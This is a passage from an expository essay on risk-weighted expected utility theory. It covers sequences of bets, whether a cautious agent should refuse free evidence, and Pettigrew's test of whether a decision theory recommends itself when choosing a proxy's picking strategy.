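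| Independent tosses | EU | REU | REU per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 41.5 | 0.42 |

Thoma gives $4,004.56 as the value of a hundred tosses, but the formula yields $4,154.77. As the number of tosses grows, good and bad luck tend to balance, and the REU of each toss approaches its expected utility of 0.5. Buchak proves a general result of this kind in *Risk and Rationality*.

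Nobody faces just one risky choice, so this is less clearly a success for REU than it looks. Thoma mentions deciding every day whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, and whether to have lunch somewhere dull or somewhere that may be very good or very bad. If such choices have the same structure as the tosses, an agent who considers two of them together will play safe, and one who considers three together will take the risk each time. So we need to know how many choices she should consider at once.

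Thoma takes from Joyce the common view that an agent may consider a small part of her situation only if she has reason to think she would reach the same decision by considering all of it. A cautious agent who considers her whole life and keeps to her plans will accept nearly every small gamble with positive expected utility, so she will behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser. This implies that Samuelson's colleague was wrong to refuse the single bet, and Thoma sees little reason to prefer REU to a simpler theory with nearly the same recommendations.

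If the agent may instead group her choices however she likes, or need not keep to her plans, the same risk function permits her to accept all the tosses, refuse them all, or accept only some, so it gives her little guidance. Buchak also meant the function to represent a stable trait, where a person falls between prudence and boldness, but a bold person who considers each toss separately may refuse tosses that a timid person accepts as part of a long series.

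A foresighted agent's choices depend on whether she learns the results as she goes or only at the end, although Thoma says this makes no difference. If she learns each result before the next toss, the last toss is always worth −0.25 to her, so she will decline it. The toss before it is then in effect the last, and by the same reasoning she will decline them all. If she learns nothing until the end, she considers each new toss without knowing the results of those she has already accepted. Accepting a third toss after two raises the value of her position from −0.125 to 0.09, so she would accept it, and by working backwards she will accept all three.

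An agent who takes account of her other unresolved risks can therefore come to choose more as expected utility theory recommends, without being resolute. Rabin's toss, which wins $11 or loses $10, is worth −$4.75 on its own to someone who values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p². But if her other finances are uncertain, independently of the toss, and that uncertainty follows a bell curve, she should accept the toss once the curve's standard deviation exceeds about $62. Almost anyone with a pension or a car faces more uncertainty than this.

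### How much caution survives

Buchak cannot easily avoid this problem by letting agents consider each choice separately. In her reply to Joyce, written before Thoma's article, she insists that a bet's value depends on the other bets an agent holds and expects to face, which is how Jacob got his 40 cents.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts that a long enough series of other risks makes REU agree with expected utility, and proves a version of this for any continuous risk function. He then argues that the exceptions are too important to ignore. One exception is that a cautious agent choosing between options with the same expected utility always prefers the safe one, however many other risks she faces. For example, Buchak's Bob would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. But other risks can make this preference very weak. With r(p) = p² and no other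 risks, Bob would give up as much as $25 to avoid the toss, but if his other finances have a standard deviation of $1,000, he would give up only about 70 cents.

Another exception arises because a human life may be too short for repetition to make the risky option preferable. Wilkinson compares a donation that certainly cures one person of blindness with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. He claims that an agent with r(p) = p² will prefer the risky donation if she makes the choice at least 11 times. That number is far too low. Eleven risky donations are worth only about 1.1 to her, against 11 for the safe ones, and she prefers the risky ones only after more than 300,000 repetitions. The corrected number supports his conclusion more strongly than his own does.

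The most important exception is high-stakes choices. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² faces 10,000 independent coin tosses, each for 2 units or nothing. An even chance of winning 20 or losing 10, taken on top of these tosses, is worth about 4.4 to her, close to its expected utility of 5. But an even chance of winning 2,000 or losing 1,000 is worth about −220, although its expected utility is 500. Few people choose a career many times, and a political leader may decide only once whether to start a war. Wilkinson points out that utilitarianism and Kantian ethics agree about most everyday decisions, and that nobody rejects either theory for that reason.

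This weakens the first half of Thoma's dilemma and suggests an answer to the second. An agent who always considers her whole situation does have a steady attitude to risk. She is nearly neutral about gambles that are small compared with the other risks in her life, and cautious about large ones. This partly meets Armendt's complaint that REU requires the same caution whatever the stakes. But people who turn down small favourable bets do not have this attitude, so Buchak can no longer count their refusals among the choices her theory makes rational.

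Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Risk Writ Large* (2017) that risk functions may not account for even the Allais choices, despite their high stakes. Money is not an end in itself, and a person with a million may still have a bad life, so they replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ leads an agent to choose both 1A and 2B. With narrower curves, some of these functions do, but the agent must then be almost certain that a million would improve her life.

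Buchak replies that the curves have the wrong shape. Winning £1 million makes a bad life much less likely without ruling it out, so its curve should have a long tail on the bad side, while the curve for winning nothing should have one on the good side. With tails like these, and with £5 million worth 1.3 times as much as £1 million, an agent with r(p) = p² can choose 1A and 2B at standard deviations of up to about 0.17. She admits that such numbers are speculative. She also replies that people who consider the Allais choices treat the prizes as final, as one should in a thought experiment. Almost nobody will face these choices, and she cares about them because the reasoning behind them seems sound. This reply defends the example, but it also means that someone could find the reasoning sound and still rarely have occasion to act on it.

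## Whether a risk-averse agent should refuse free evidence

The agent in Briggs's case gave up a bonus to avoid hearing whether her ticket was one of the first eleven. She would also refuse this information if it were free but came with no bonus. This seems strange, because most of us think that someone facing a decision should look at relevant evidence if it is free and she can trust herself to interpret it properly. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this follows from expected utility theory.

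### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts, and can first learn which of the propositions E₁ to Eₘ is true, where exactly one of them is. Good assumes that she will conditionalise, so her new credences will be her earlier ones conditional on what she learns. She will then choose an act with the highest expected utility by her new credences, and she is certain of all this in advance. Looking doesn't lower her utility or affect which state is actual.

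Let A be the act she would choose without looking, and let EU(A | E₁) be its expected utility by the credences she would have after learning E₁. Then

EU(A) = p(E₁) × EU(A | E₁) + … + p(Eₘ) × EU(A | Eₘ)

If she looks and learns E₁, A is still available, so she will choose an act whose expected utility is at least EU(A | E₁). The same goes for every other result. Looking first therefore replaces each term in the sum with one at least as large, so it cannot lower her expected utility. It raises her expected utility if there is some chance of a result that would make another act better than A.

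In the first Allais decision, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an expected utility maximiser takes 1B, which is worth 1.09. If she could first ask whether ticket 1 had won, she would switch to 1A on hearing that it had, so choosing after asking is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.10.

Others saw this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had a similar result in an unpublished note. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false without the theorem's assumptions. For example, someone who learns how a film ends may enjoy it less, so that evidence isn't free for her.

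### Where the proof fails for REU

The proof relies on an act's value being the average of its values after each possible result. REU doesn't have this property. Here are the values of 1A and 1B for an agent with r(p) = p²:

| | 1A | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| If she learns that the ticket is one of 1–11 | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 |
| If she learns that it is one of 12–100 | 1 | 1 |
| If she learns nothing | 1 | 0.9901 |

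1B is at least as good as 1A after either answer, but worse than 1A with no answer. As in Briggs's case, asking amounts to taking 1B, so she would give up to 0.0099 in utility to avoid hearing the answer.

In the second Allais decision she takes 2B with or without the information, so she has no reason to avoid it. Other people who make the Allais choices might prefer the sure million after learning that the ticket is one of 1 to 11, and they would avoid the information in the second decision instead. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, point out that anyone who makes both choices must want to avoid it in one decision or the other because, as in Hammond's argument, learning that the ticket is one of 1 to 11 would make them reverse one of their original preferences. They credit Peter Wakker (1988) with the more general result that any theory allowing violations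 of the sure-thing principle will sometimes favour refusing free evidence. Both results assume that the agent is foresighted, not resolute.

### Buchak's defence

Buchak defends a risk-averse agent's refusal of free evidence in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). She argues that evidence can mislead an agent by giving her good reason to do something that turns out worse than what she would otherwise have done. A cautious agent may reasonably think that this risk outweighs the chance of being led to something better.

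In the Allais case, the agent gambles if she learns that the ticket is one of 1 to 11. This evidence is misleading if the ticket is number 1, because she then loses a million. If it is one of 2 to 11, she gets five million instead of one. The loss and the gain are each 1 unit of utility, and the gain is ten times as probable. But she weights the gain by only r(0.10) = 0.01 and the loss by 1 − r(0.99) = 0.0199, so she would give up the difference of 0.0099 in utility to stay ignorant.

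She would still accept some free evidence despite her caution. For example, she would gladly learn whether ticket 1 had won, since she could then take 1A if it had and 1B if it hadn't. This would guarantee her a million and leave her a 10% chance of five million, which is worth 1.01. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Buchak notes that refusals arise when the evidence is informative enough to change what the agent does but not decisive.

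In the earlier coin toss, for example, the agent can take a sure unit or a toss that pays three units on heads and nothing on tails. Suppose the coin has already landed, and a friend who glimpsed it offers to say which side came up. The friend is equally likely to be right whether the coin landed heads or tails.

| Chance that the friend is right | REU of the toss after hearing "heads" | REU of listening | EU of listening |
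|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.92 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the cautious agent doesn't listen to her friend, she takes the sure unit, which is worth 1. A friend who is right 55% of the time can't change her mind, so listening makes no difference. If the friend is right 65% of the time, hearing "heads" would lead her to take the toss. Before listening, she considers that plan worse than taking the sure unit, so she refuses to listen. At 80%, she thinks the plan is better than the sure unit and wants to listen. She refuses only when the friend's reliability is between about 58% and 72%. An expected utility maximiser is never worse off for listening.

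Buchak's explanation fits the numbers, but "misleading" may suggest a mistake that the agent never makes. If she heard that her ticket was numbered from 1 to 11, she would be right to think that 1B had a 10/11 chance of paying five million. She refuses to listen because she now disapproves of a choice that she would approve of after listening, even though she would then know more and have the same utilities and risk function.

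Still, someone who accepts the Allais choices can't easily object to the refusal. Listening has the same outcomes as 1B, so if it is rational to prefer 1A to 1B, and the agent can't bind herself to a later choice, it must be rational to prefer not to listen. Critics can reply that the refusal is odd, and that this is a reason to doubt that preferring 1A was rational for someone who would later want 1B.

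### Whether accuracy requires her to look

Buchak also distinguishes practical reasons for gathering evidence from epistemic ones, which concern having true beliefs and accurate credences. Her defence allows that a risk-averse agent may be practically rational to refuse free evidence, yet epistemically at fault for doing so. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails, because REU can also make it epistemically rational to refuse.

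They assume that gathering evidence is epistemically rational when it promotes accuracy. For example, a scientist has an epistemic reason not to run a quick test that would destroy the only sample and so prevent a better test. They also assume that a cautious agent should pursue accuracy as cautiously as she pursues anything else. On Buchak's view, the risk function describes how an agent pursues any of her goals, so it would be odd if it did not apply to accuracy.

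The usual measure of accuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. But a cautious agent who uses this measure will think some other credence better than her own. With r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.8, she would expect to do best with a credence of 0.64. If she adopted it, she would then prefer ½, and she would have made both changes without new evidence. In his 2022 post *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew says that Campbell-Moore and Salow's work on this problem is the closest he knows to his own question of whether a decision theory would choose itself.

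To avoid the problem, Campbell-Moore and Salow measure accuracy so that each agent ranks her own credence first. For r(p) = p², one suitable score for a credence y is

−(squared distance from the truth) / (the larger of y and 1 − y)

Suppose a doctor with this risk function has a credence of 0.65 that a patient has an infection. A free test is equally likely to come out positive, which would raise her credence to 0.7, or negative, which would lower it to 0.6. The numbers are Campbell-Moore and Salow's, though the doctor is not. She cares here only about the accuracy of her credence in the infection, and the scores are as follows:

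| | Positive, not infected | Negative, not infected | Negative, infected | Positive, infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Don't test | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Test | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The test makes her less accurate in the first and third columns, where its result is misleading. Not testing has a risk-weighted value of −0.455 and testing has −0.470, so she should not test. An expected utility maximiser using the usual squared measure of accuracy would test, because testing raises the expected score from −0.2275 to −0.225.

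This result does not depend on the particular score. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that for any smooth risk function with r(p) below p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case in which looking is worse than not looking. In that case, looking is worse on every measure that ranks the agent's own credence first, treats truth and falsehood symmetrically and never penalises a credence for being closer to the truth. The evidence in these cases is weak. In the coin example, weak evidence could not change the agent's choice, so she had no practical reason to avoid it. But any relevant evidence changes her credence a little and can move it away from the truth.

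A defender of the compromise can reply that epistemic rationality concerns ordinary expected accuracy, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. But then an agent who cared only about accuracy could have practical reasons to refuse a test and epistemic reasons to run it, even though her goal was the same in both cases. Alternatively, the defender can judge the doctor by any permissible attitude to risk rather than by the doctor's own. Since risk neutrality is surely permissible, testing is then always permitted, though still not always required.

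The argument also raises a problem for Buchak's theory as a whole. No single measure of accuracy leads both an agent with r(p) = p and an agent with r(p) = p² to rank their own credences first. So what counts as accurate must depend on the agent's attitude to risk, but REU was appealing partly because it kept that attitude separate from what she values. Campbell-Moore and Salow do not say whether we should conclude that avoiding evidence can be rational or that this kind of caution cannot be.

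### Whether she should conditionalise

The doctor refused the test on the assumption that she would conditionalise on its result. Many of the usual arguments for conditionalising assume expected utility theory, so a cautious agent might have reason to update differently. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) work out an alternative in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*.

Suppose the doctor chooses a plan before the test, specifying one credence for a positive result and another for a negative one, and wants the plan with the highest risk-weighted accuracy. If r(p) = p, the best plan is to conditionalise. For a cautious agent it almost never is. Her best plan usually comes from this procedure:

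1. List the four combinations of test result and truth from the least accurate to the most accurate under the plan.
2. Give each one a weight, equal to r(the probability of being at least that accurate) minus r(the probability of being more accurate).
3. For each test result, divide the weight of "infected" by the total weight of the two combinations with that result. Call the answer d.
4. After that result, adopt the credence y for which r(y) = d. If the credence is to be below ½, use r(1 − y) = 1 − d instead.

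Suppose the test is stronger but still equally likely to come out positive or negative. Conditionalising would give the doctor a credence of 0.95 after a positive result and 0.70 after a negative one.

| | Credence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, not infected | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Negative, not infected | 0.15 | 0.270 |
| Negative, infected | 0.35 | 0.455 |
| Positive, infected | 0.475 | 0.226 |

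For a negative result, d is 0.455/0.725, or about 0.63. Its square root is 0.79, so she should plan to adopt a credence of 0.79 rather than the 0.70 she would reach by conditionalising. For a positive result, d is about 0.82, and she should plan to adopt 0.91 rather than 0.95. The best plan keeps her closer to her present credence of 0.825. Its value is −0.286, compared with −0.289 for not testing and −0.295 for testing and conditionalising. She would therefore refuse the test if she expected to conditionalise, but accept it if she expected to follow the plan.

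An agent who follows her best plan never has an accuracy-based reason to refuse evidence. One available plan is to keep her credence whatever she learns, so the best plan must be at least as good as not looking. Sometimes, though, keeping her credence is the best plan. If the test would move her credence from 0.75 to 0.80 or 0.70, with equal probability, the procedure fails, because the credences it yields don't fit the ordering in its first step. Her best plan is then to stay at 0.75 either way, and taking the test is no worse than refusing it only because she plans to ignore the result.

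Campbell-Moore and Salow think she should not follow such plans. After a positive test, she can compare credences over just the two remaining possibilities, infected and not infected. With r(p) = p², the best credence is then the conditional one. Some other risk functions need an adjustment, because otherwise the comparison can depend on how likely the result was beforehand. They illustrate the problem with a bet on a fair coin that wins 2 or loses 1. For one risk function, the plan of accepting the bet if someone offers it is worth −0.125 when the chance of an offer is ½, but about 0.24 when the chance is 0.9. (They give about ½ for the second value, but their formula yields 0.24.) It would be absurd if whether the bet was worth taking depended on the chance of an offer.

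Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total removes the absurdity and makes conditionalising best for every risk function. But conditionalising is this same division, so the argument may be circular. Campbell-Moore and Salow also suggest rescaling the risk function instead of the probabilities, but are not sure this avoids the circularity.

Their case against the plans is more persuasive. The Allais agent plans to take 1A in the first decision and 2B in the second, but once she learns that her ticket is one of 1 to 11, she can no longer prefer both choices to their alternatives. This is true however she updates, provided she revises her credences in the same way in both decisions. Defenders of REU who reject resolute choice already accept that she may abandon a plan about what to choose. They would need a special reason to hold her to a plan about her credences, and it seems she could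 reconsider that plan too, after learning the result but before revising her credences.

A defender who accepts resolute choice can say that a risk-averse agent need not refuse free evidence when making practical decisions. But if the agent also values accuracy in the way Campbell-Moore and Salow describe, the agent should be just as resolute about her credences. She would then look at the result of the test that could move her credence from 0.75 to 0.80 or 0.70, understand it, and keep her credence at 0.75.

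## Asking a decision theory to judge itself

The arguments from sequences of bets and from free evidence each concern one kind of situation. To judge whether a cautious agent's way of choosing makes up for its failures there elsewhere, we have to weigh its results in some decisions against its results in others. As Pettigrew points out in his 2023 draft, decision theories differ on how to do this weighing.

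Averaging a theory's results over all the decisions an agent might face would favour expected utility theory from the start, because that theory recommends averaging, as Pettigrew admits in *Self-recommending decision theories*. He instead evaluates each theory by its own standards. An agent who accepts REU uses REU to work out whether she would do best by choosing with REU, and an agent who accepts maximin uses maximin. If her theory turns out to forbid choosing as it recommends, she can't object that the test relied on a rival theory's standards.

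### How the test works

An agent who instructs her stockbroker in advance must say what to buy in each case that might arise. An agent who names a proxy, and knows what each candidate would choose in any decision, faces a similar choice. In both cases she is choosing a picking strategy, a rule that names one option for each decision she might face. Pettigrew and colleagues set up this higher-order choice as follows:

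1. The agent has a credence in each state of the world, as before, and also a credence in facing each decision.
2. The states of the higher-order choice are combinations, such as "the coin lands heads and the broker has to choose between these two investments".
3. The options are the picking strategies.
4. The utility of a strategy in a combined state is the utility, in that state of the world, of the option it picks in that decision.
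5. The agent applies her decision theory to the strategies, just as she would to any other options.

A strategy follows a theory if it never picks an option that the theory forbids. The test is whether the theory permits the strategies that follow it.

For example, suppose the broker will have to choose between a coin toss and a sure sum. The toss pays 3 units on heads and nothing on tails, and the sure sum is either 1 unit or 2. The agent thinks the two sums equally likely and the coin fair, so each combined state has a credence of ¼. She has four strategies:

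| Strategy | Sum is 1, heads | Sum is 1, tails | Sum is 2, heads | Sum is 2, tails | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always toss | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Refuse 1 and toss, but accept 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Accept 1, but refuse 2 and toss | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |

If she maximises expected utility, she values the toss at 1.5, so she will choose it over a sure 1 but not over a sure 2. The third strategy consists of these two choices and has the highest expected utility of the four, so expected utility theory passes the test in this case.

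A strategy's utility depends only on the options it picks. The broker charges nothing, makes no mistakes and needs no time to work out what the instructions imply. So if a theory forbids its own strategies, the reason can't be that the theory is hard to use. The agent must also be uncertain about which decision lies ahead. If she were sure, choosing a strategy would amount to choosing an option, and the theory would recommend the strategy that picks the option it recommends.

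In a May 2025 lecture, Pettigrew distinguishes three results and explains each in terms of who the agent would let choose for her. The candidates all use her decision theory and share her credences, utilities and any attitude to risk she has.

- A theory is strongly self-recommending if it permits every strategy that follows it. She would be happy with any of these people as her proxy.
- It is weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of the strategies that follow it. She would turn some of these people down.
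- It is strongly self-undermining if it forbids all of them. She would turn down everyone who chooses as her theory recommends.

The difference between weak and strong matters only for theories that sometimes permit more than one option. If a theory always permits exactly one option, only one strategy follows it, so forbidding that strategy means forbidding every strategy that follows the theory.

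Whether a theory passes depends on the agent's credences about the world and about the decisions she will face, and on her attitude to risk if the theory allows for one. The same theory can therefore pass for one agent and fail for another, or pass until the agent changes her mind about which decisions are likely. Passing also doesn't show that a theory is good, since a theory that permits every option in every decision is strongly self-recommending but useless. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore use the test only to eliminate theories.

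In earlier versions of the test, in the 2022 post and the 2023 draft, the agent chose among decision theories themselves. But if a theory permits two options, knowing that she will use it doesn't tell us what she will get. Pettigrew therefore had to specify how she would break ties, and in the draft he made this part of the state of the world. Picking strategies avoid the problem because each specifies a single option for every decision.

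### Why expected utility theory passes

The example above was no accident. Write μ(D) for the agent's credence that she will face decision D, and s(D) for the option that strategy s picks there. If the state of the world is independent of the decision she faces, each combined state has a credence of μ(D) × p(state). For each decision, we can add up the terms for the different states, which gives μ(D) times the expected utility of the option picked. The expected utility of the whole strategy is therefore

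EU(s) = μ(D₁) × EU(s(D₁)) + … + μ(Dₘ) × EU(s(Dₘ))

For the best strategy in the table, this is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.75.

Each term depends only on what the strategy picks in one decision. A strategy that picks an option with the highest expected utility in every decision makes every term as large as possible, so no other strategy has a larger total. If two options tie for best, picking either gives the same term. Expected utility theory therefore permits every strategy that follows it, whatever the agent's credences about the decisions ahead, and is strongly self-recommending.

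Expected utility theory also forbids nearly all other strategies. If a strategy picks a worse option in some decision to which the agent gives a credence above zero, the term for that decision is smaller than it could be. No other term can make up the difference, because none can exceed its maximum. The exceptions are strategies that depart from the theory only in decisions the agent is certain not to face. If there are infinitely many possible decisions, the sum becomes an integral, and a strategy may depart from the theory in any set of decisions with total probability zero. The theory usually permits just one option, so it doesn't pass the test by being permissive.

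Good's theorem also relies on this step from the best parts to the best whole, which REU does not allow. The proof therefore gives someone who accepts REU no new reason to average utilities. It shows that an agent who averages them will never want her proxy to choose differently from her, but it leaves open whether the same is true of agents who don't.

### Setting a price in advance

Pettigrew's lecture and his 2023 draft use an example with a range of possible decisions. A bookmaker will offer the agent a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if Paolini wins her match and nothing if she loses. The agent doesn't know what the price t will be, and thinks every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She has to tell her broker now at which prices to buy.

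Let p be her credence that Paolini will win. Buying at price t has an expected utility of p − t, and declining has 0. If she tells the broker to buy at every price below some cut-off c, her expected utility is the integral of p − t from 0 to c:

EU(cut-off c) = pc − c²/2

The slope of this is p − c, so it rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. The best cut-off is therefore her own credence. For an agent who is 60% confident that Paolini will win, the values are:

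| Cut-off | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With a lower cut-off, she misses some bets that cost less than they are worth to her, and with a higher one, she buys some that cost more. The same reasoning covers instructions with no single cut-off, such as buying only between 0.2 and 0.4. Under any instructions, she misses a gain whenever the broker declines a price below 0.6 and takes an expected loss whenever he buys at a price above 0.6.

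Pettigrew's conclusion that the agent will delegate only to people who maximise expected utility with her own credence is slightly too strong. A proxy who follows REU with r(p) = p², and has a credence of about 0.77 that Paolini will win, also buys at every price below 0.6. The agent should be just as happy with him, since the test depends only on what a proxy picks. Their choices could differ if the bookmaker might offer a bet on Paolini losing instead, because the agent would pay up to 0.4 for that bet and this proxy only about 0.05.

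The wider the range of decisions the agent thinks she might face, the fewer people she can trust to choose exactly as she would want. If she knew that the price would be either 0.2 or 0.9, for example, any cut-off between them would do equally well, so she could accept proxies with very different credences.

### What has to be independent

The proof uses Savage's assumption that states do not depend on acts when it gives a combined state the same credence whichever strategy the agent is considering. Newcomb's problem shows what can happen without this assumption. A very reliable predictor of people's choices has put £1 million in a closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take a second box as well, which contains £1,000. Causal decision theory, a version of expected utility theory that evaluates acts by their effects, recommends taking both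 boxes, because she can no longer affect what is in them. But if she could commit to a strategy before he made his prediction, the theory would recommend committing to take only the closed box, because this would make him more likely to put the million there.

Pettigrew and colleagues set this kind of case aside because the agent's choice of strategy improves the decision she will later face. They claim only that Savage's version of expected utility theory passes. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew leaves open whether causal decision theory undermines itself. He asks the same about its rival, evidential decision theory, in which the agent treats her own acts as evidence about the state. In his lecture, he raises the worry that every theory designed for such cases might undermine itself.

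The proof above also assumed that the decision the agent faces tells her nothing about the state of the world. This is often false. For example, a bookmaker who offers a bet on Paolini at a suspiciously low price may have heard that she is injured. The 2022 post does not need the assumption, the 2023 draft relies on it, and the 2025 paper begins with it for simplicity and then drops it.

Suppose the price will be either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal probability. The agent's credence in a win is ½, but it would fall to 0.2 if she learned the price was 0.3 and rise to 0.8 if she learned it was 0.6. If her instructions are based on her present credence, the broker buys at 0.3 and declines at 0.6, which has an expected utility of ½ × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.05. If they are based on the credence she would have after learning each price, the broker declines at 0.3 and buys at 0.6, which has an expected utility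 of ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

In the general proof, we replace each option's expected utility with its expected utility conditional on the agent facing that decision. A strategy's expected utility is still a sum with one term for each decision, so the best strategy still picks the best option in each decision. Expected utility theory therefore recommends the strategies that follow it, provided the agent conditionalises on the decision she faces before she chooses.

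### From consumer magazines to decision theories

The idea that a method should recommend itself is much older than Pettigrew's post. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis, 1971) applied it to inductive methods, which are rules for forming estimates from evidence. We need such a method to estimate anything, including how accurate these methods are. Lewis called a method immodest if someone who used it would estimate it to be at least as accurate as any rival, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt a method that wasn't immodest. He compared such a method to a product-review magazine that recommends a competitor over itself. If *Consumer Bulletin* rated *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable, he wrote, "you could not possibly trust Consumer Bulletin completely thereafter".

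Lewis tried the test on a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap for predicting from observed frequencies. Under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest. Sometimes it is the most extreme of them, and someone who used it and drew three red balls and no others would become certain that the next would be red. Lewis thought nobody should adopt that method, even though its immodesty seemed a good reason to choose it, and suggested reconsidering the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman then proposed leaving out of the estimate any possibilities that the evidence had ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest.

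So the result of a self-test can depend heavily on how one measures success. This is less of a problem in decision theory, where the measure is the agent's own utility, but the result can still depend somewhat on which decisions one chooses to count as possible.

Another line of work began with Good's theorem. In 1976, Peter Brown adapted it to show that an agent who knows which decision she will face expects to do at least as well by conditionalising as by responding to evidence in any other way. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish dropped the assumption that she knows the decision, and Levinstein drew out the philosophical consequences in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017). Both asked how well a person's credences guide her actions when she could face any of a range of decisions.

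The bet on Paolini shows how they answer it. An expected utility maximiser with credence c in a win buys at every price below c. If Paolini wins, the bettor earns c − c²/2 on average over the possible prices, which is ½(1 − c)² less than the ½ she would have earned by buying at every price. If Paolini loses, the bettor loses c²/2 on average, when she could have lost nothing by never buying. Either way, the shortfall is half the squared distance between her credence and the truth, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

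This gives the usual measure of accuracy, squared distance, a practical meaning. If she thinks some prices are more likely than others, the measure changes, because mistakes matter more in the range where the price is likely to fall. Levinstein says the right measure for an agent depends on the sorts of decisions she expects to face. But as long as the price has some chance of falling in every interval, however small, she will expect to do better with her own credence than with any other.

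Schervish and Levinstein assume that people maximise expected utility, and they compare credences. In his 2022 post, Pettigrew keeps the credences fixed and compares ways of choosing. The idea seemed so natural to him that he was fairly sure someone had already explored it, and he asked readers to tell him where. The post doesn't mention Lewis, but the 2025 paper quotes Lewis's remark about the two magazines.

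## When a risk-sensitive theory recommends a different rule

An agent who maximises expected utility never wants her broker to choose differently than she would, because she values a strategy by adding up one term for each decision. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks among all the outcomes she might get. A strategy's outcomes come from all the decisions she might face, so an option that is best when a decision is considered alone may not be part of the best strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues show this with the Allais choices.

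### Instructions for an Allais investor

Suppose an agent may have to choose between two investments. The safe one pays £1 million whatever happens. The risky one pays £5 million unless a certain company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. Her credence that the company will go bust is 1/11. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the prizes and r(p) = p², the safe investment is worth 1 to her and the risky one about 1.65, so she would pick the risky one.

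She has to instruct her stockbroker before she knows whether this choice will arise. Her credence that it will is 11%. Otherwise she will simply receive £1 million, and her instructions will make no difference. Her two strategies have these outcomes:

| | Choice arises, company goes bust | Choice arises, company survives | No choice arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01 | 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 | 0.89 |
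| Pick the safe investment | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Pick the risky investment | £0 | £5m | £1m |

This is the first Allais decision with new labels. The agent values the safe instruction at 1 and the risky one at 0.9901, so she wants the broker to pick the safe investment, but she would pick the risky one if she made the choice herself. Picking the risky investment is the only strategy that follows her theory, and her theory forbids it, so the theory is strongly self-undermining for her.

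The argument assumes that the agent's theory is what Pettigrew and colleagues call structural, meaning that its recommendations depend only on how likely she thinks each level of utility is, not on what the outcomes consist of. REU meets this condition because Buchak's formula contains only utilities, credences and a risk function. The formula applies in the same way whether the agent is unsure about a lottery ticket or about which decision lies ahead.

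The figure of 11% reproduces Allais's numbers, but the conflict doesn't depend on it. If the choice arises with probability α, the risky instruction is worth (1 − α/11)² + (10α/11)², which is below 1 whenever α is below 22/101, or about 22%. So the agent disagrees with her proxy whenever she thinks the choice is fairly unlikely to arise and expects a sure million if it doesn't arise.

Other people who make the Allais choices would pick the safe investment for themselves. For them, Pettigrew and colleagues change the example so that the agent receives nothing, instead of £1 million, if the choice doesn't arise. Telling the broker to pick the safe investment then gives her an 11% chance of £1 million (option 2A), while telling him to pick the risky one gives her a 10% chance of £5 million (option 2B). She prefers 2B, so she wants the broker to take a risk that she would refuse herself.

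An agent whose risk function is a power of p never has this second problem. Comparing 2A with 2B always gives her the same answer as comparing the two investments, because r(0.10)/r(0.11) equals r(10/11). But weighted-linear utility can produce the problem. With the earlier weights of 12, 1 and 1 for £0, £1 million and £5 million, the agent values the safe investment at 1 and the risky one at 20/22, or about 0.91. If she gets nothing when the choice doesn't arise, the safe instruction is worth about 0.010 and the risky one about 0.018. She wants the broker to take the risk unless she is more than about 98% sure that the choice will arise. As in the Allais choices, this happens because £0 counts for less in a gamble that is worth little.

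An agent might also be indifferent between the two investments. Suppose r(p) = p² again, but £5 million has a utility of only 1.21. Both investments are then worth exactly 1, so REU permits her to pick either. If she will otherwise receive £1 million, the risky instruction is worth 0.9822 and the safe one 1. REU therefore permits one of the two strategies that follow it and forbids the other, so it is only weakly self-undermining.

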